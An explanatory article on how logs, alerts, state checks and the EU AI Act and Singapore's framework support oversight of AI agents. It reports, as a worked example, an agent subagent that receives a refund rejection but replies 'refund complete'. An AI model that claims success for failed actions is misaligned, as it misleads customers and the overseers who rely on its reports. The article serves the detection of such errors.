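A main agent's log can omit errors made by its subagents. Suppose the main agent gives the refund to a subagent, which receives the rejection but replies "refund complete". If the main agent's log contains only this reply, its final message looks correct. To find the error, an investigator needs the subagent's steps and a link to the step that started it. OpenTelemetry's conventions for the Model Context Protocol use a web standard, W3C Trace Context, to pass such links between programs. If one program in the chain doesn't forward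 the link, the later steps may appear to belong to an unrelated run.

Companies that provide models often lack these links as well. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code, its own product, but has no reliable way to tell which requests to its public API belong to the same run. It can see that a model ordered a financial trade, but not whether the customer's software executed it or whether the exercise was a simulation. Its estimate that 73% of tool calls involved a person in some way therefore depends on the contents of individual requests.

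This limits what a model provider can detect. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, the violation appears only when someone connects the copying with the sending, and a provider that sees two separate requests can't connect them. Customers could attach a run identifier to each request, but this would also let the provider follow their work more closely. Anthropic wants the industry to develop methods that protect privacy. Until then, the company that runs the agent is usually the only one that can assemble the full record.

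### How a log becomes an alert

A log helps detect errors only if someone reads it. The program in Wu's system that ran without its filter for five days had logged the problem, but nobody read the line. Across the 22 incidents, Wu counted at least 28 times when the system had an error signal that never reached a person in a usable form.

The simplest alert uses a threshold, such as "notify someone if more than 5% of refund calls fail within an hour". This works well when the payment service is down. It won't catch an isolated false report, because one failed call in a hundred doesn't cross the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more individual failures but also raise an alert each time an agent received an error and handled it correctly.

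A better alert for false success compares fields to find runs in which a tool call failed but the closing message claims success. Sethi and colleagues' status line makes this easier, but developers would have to add the instruction for it themselves. The researchers examined the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks, and none specified what the model should do when a tool failed.

A state check can catch failures that the tool didn't mark. After each run that mentions a refund, software queries the payment service for a refund with the same order number and amount, and alerts someone if it finds none. This takes one query per refund and doesn't rely on the agent's own account. It can still miss a claim that the software doesn't recognise, such as "the money is on its way". The check also has to run again later to catch refunds that the bank returns.

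State checks work best where a company can specify the correct result in advance. For a research summary or a reply to a complaint, people may have to review a sample. A random sample also shows roughly how common errors are. If reviewers find no errors in 300 randomly chosen runs, the true rate is probably below 1%, with 95% confidence. This assumes that they notice every error. If they notice only half, which is plausible given the experiments on people, the limit rises to about 2%.

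A company can combine the two methods by checking every refund automatically and having people review random runs and cases where the records disagree. It also has to decide who receives an alert and what that person may stop. At OpenAI, on-call staff let the test continue after the alert about the agents' message board.

Wu argues that incident reports should record how long the error went undetected and who noticed it. Most logging systems don't have these two fields, because nobody can fill them in until the investigation. With them, a company could tell whether its alerts or its customers were finding errors first.

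### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal duties on logging and oversight, but they apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These are either systems used in sensitive areas, including biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, or systems in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it in its work.

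| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 14 | Provider | People must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
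| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |

Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act sets out the purposes of the logs, and the provider chooses which fields to record.

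None of these four duties applies yet, because an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk rules. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley, a law firm. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in the sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

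Systems already on the market when the rules begin can also get a grace period, which generally lasts until their design changes significantly. This test will be hard to apply to agents, because their developers often replace the underlying model or add tools. A new model can change how an agent makes errors even if the rest of the software stays the same.

Many agents fall outside these duties. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's public API, and writing code is not one of the sensitive areas. An agent that refunds airline tickets would not normally be high-risk either, but one that ranks job applicants generally would be, even if it takes far fewer actions than a coding agent.

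### Standards and Singapore's framework

The AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards. An international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, has been in development. A company that follows a European standard formally linked to the Act can presume it meets the requirements that standard covers. OpenTelemetry's conventions don't have this legal role. They can make logs easier to exchange, but a company that uses their default settings could keep too little to investigate a wrong decision.

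Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority addressed agents more directly in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026. The voluntary framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's access to tools and data before deploying it. It also recommends that they choose the points at which a person must approve an action, test and monitor the agent, and give users the information and training to use it responsibly.

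This approach suits agents better because it starts with what an agent can do. A refund agent would need limits on its access to payments even though refunds are not a sensitive area under the EU's Act. But nobody has to follow the approach, and a company can choose approval points that look careful but produce more prompts than people can read.

### Where the rules fit agents poorly

The EU AI Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, but people can use one general agent for many purposes. An office assistant might book travel in the morning and rank job applicants in the afternoon. A company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk can count as its provider under the Act. The company would then need to ensure that the system could keep suitable logs, even though another company wrote the software and may not let customers change what it records.

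The duty to log also doesn't guarantee that a log will expose an error. A provider could record every message and tool call in the refund example but leave out the number of refunds before and after. If the tool had returned "ok", the log would show no error. Article 12 doesn't explicitly require providers to record the state as well, but its purposes could support such a requirement, since people can't monitor a system properly if they don't know what it changed.

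Responsibility for logs is also divided. The Act requires providers and deployers to keep the logs they control. In the refund example, the merchant may have the agent's trace, the model company may have the individual requests to the model, and the payment service may have the refund records. All three could keep their records for the required period without anyone being able to link them. Including the same run identifier in all three sets of records would help an investigation more than keeping another copy of the same messages.

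Six months may also be too short. Anthropic found its fourth incident about seven months after it happened, so a company that deleted its traces after six months would have had nothing to examine. The Act sets six months as a minimum and requires retention to suit the system's purpose, so providers can keep logs longer. But they may have to delete personal data sooner under data protection law, and they can't know in advance which ordinary-looking run they will need.

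The human oversight rules suit systems that advise people better than systems that take actions themselves. A recruiter can disregard a suggested ranking before it affects anyone, but if an agent has already sent the rejection letters, "reversing the output" means contacting the applicants again. Article 14 allows for this difference to some extent, because it requires oversight to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the way people use it.

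Anthropic argues against laws that would require people to approve every action, because such approvals create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It prefers to focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. The company sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but the experiments support its point about routine approvals. Its alternative is harder to enforce, because an inspector can easily check whether an approval prompt appeared, but not whether a person could have recognised the error.

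Under Article 14, people should also remain aware of automation bias, but awareness alone may not help much. The programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues knew that the automatic check covered only basic functions but still left most silent defects in place. A regulator could instead ask for evidence that oversight works, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch or the results of state checks on a random sample of approved actions. Companies could produce both from the logs described here if those logs record the state before and after each action.
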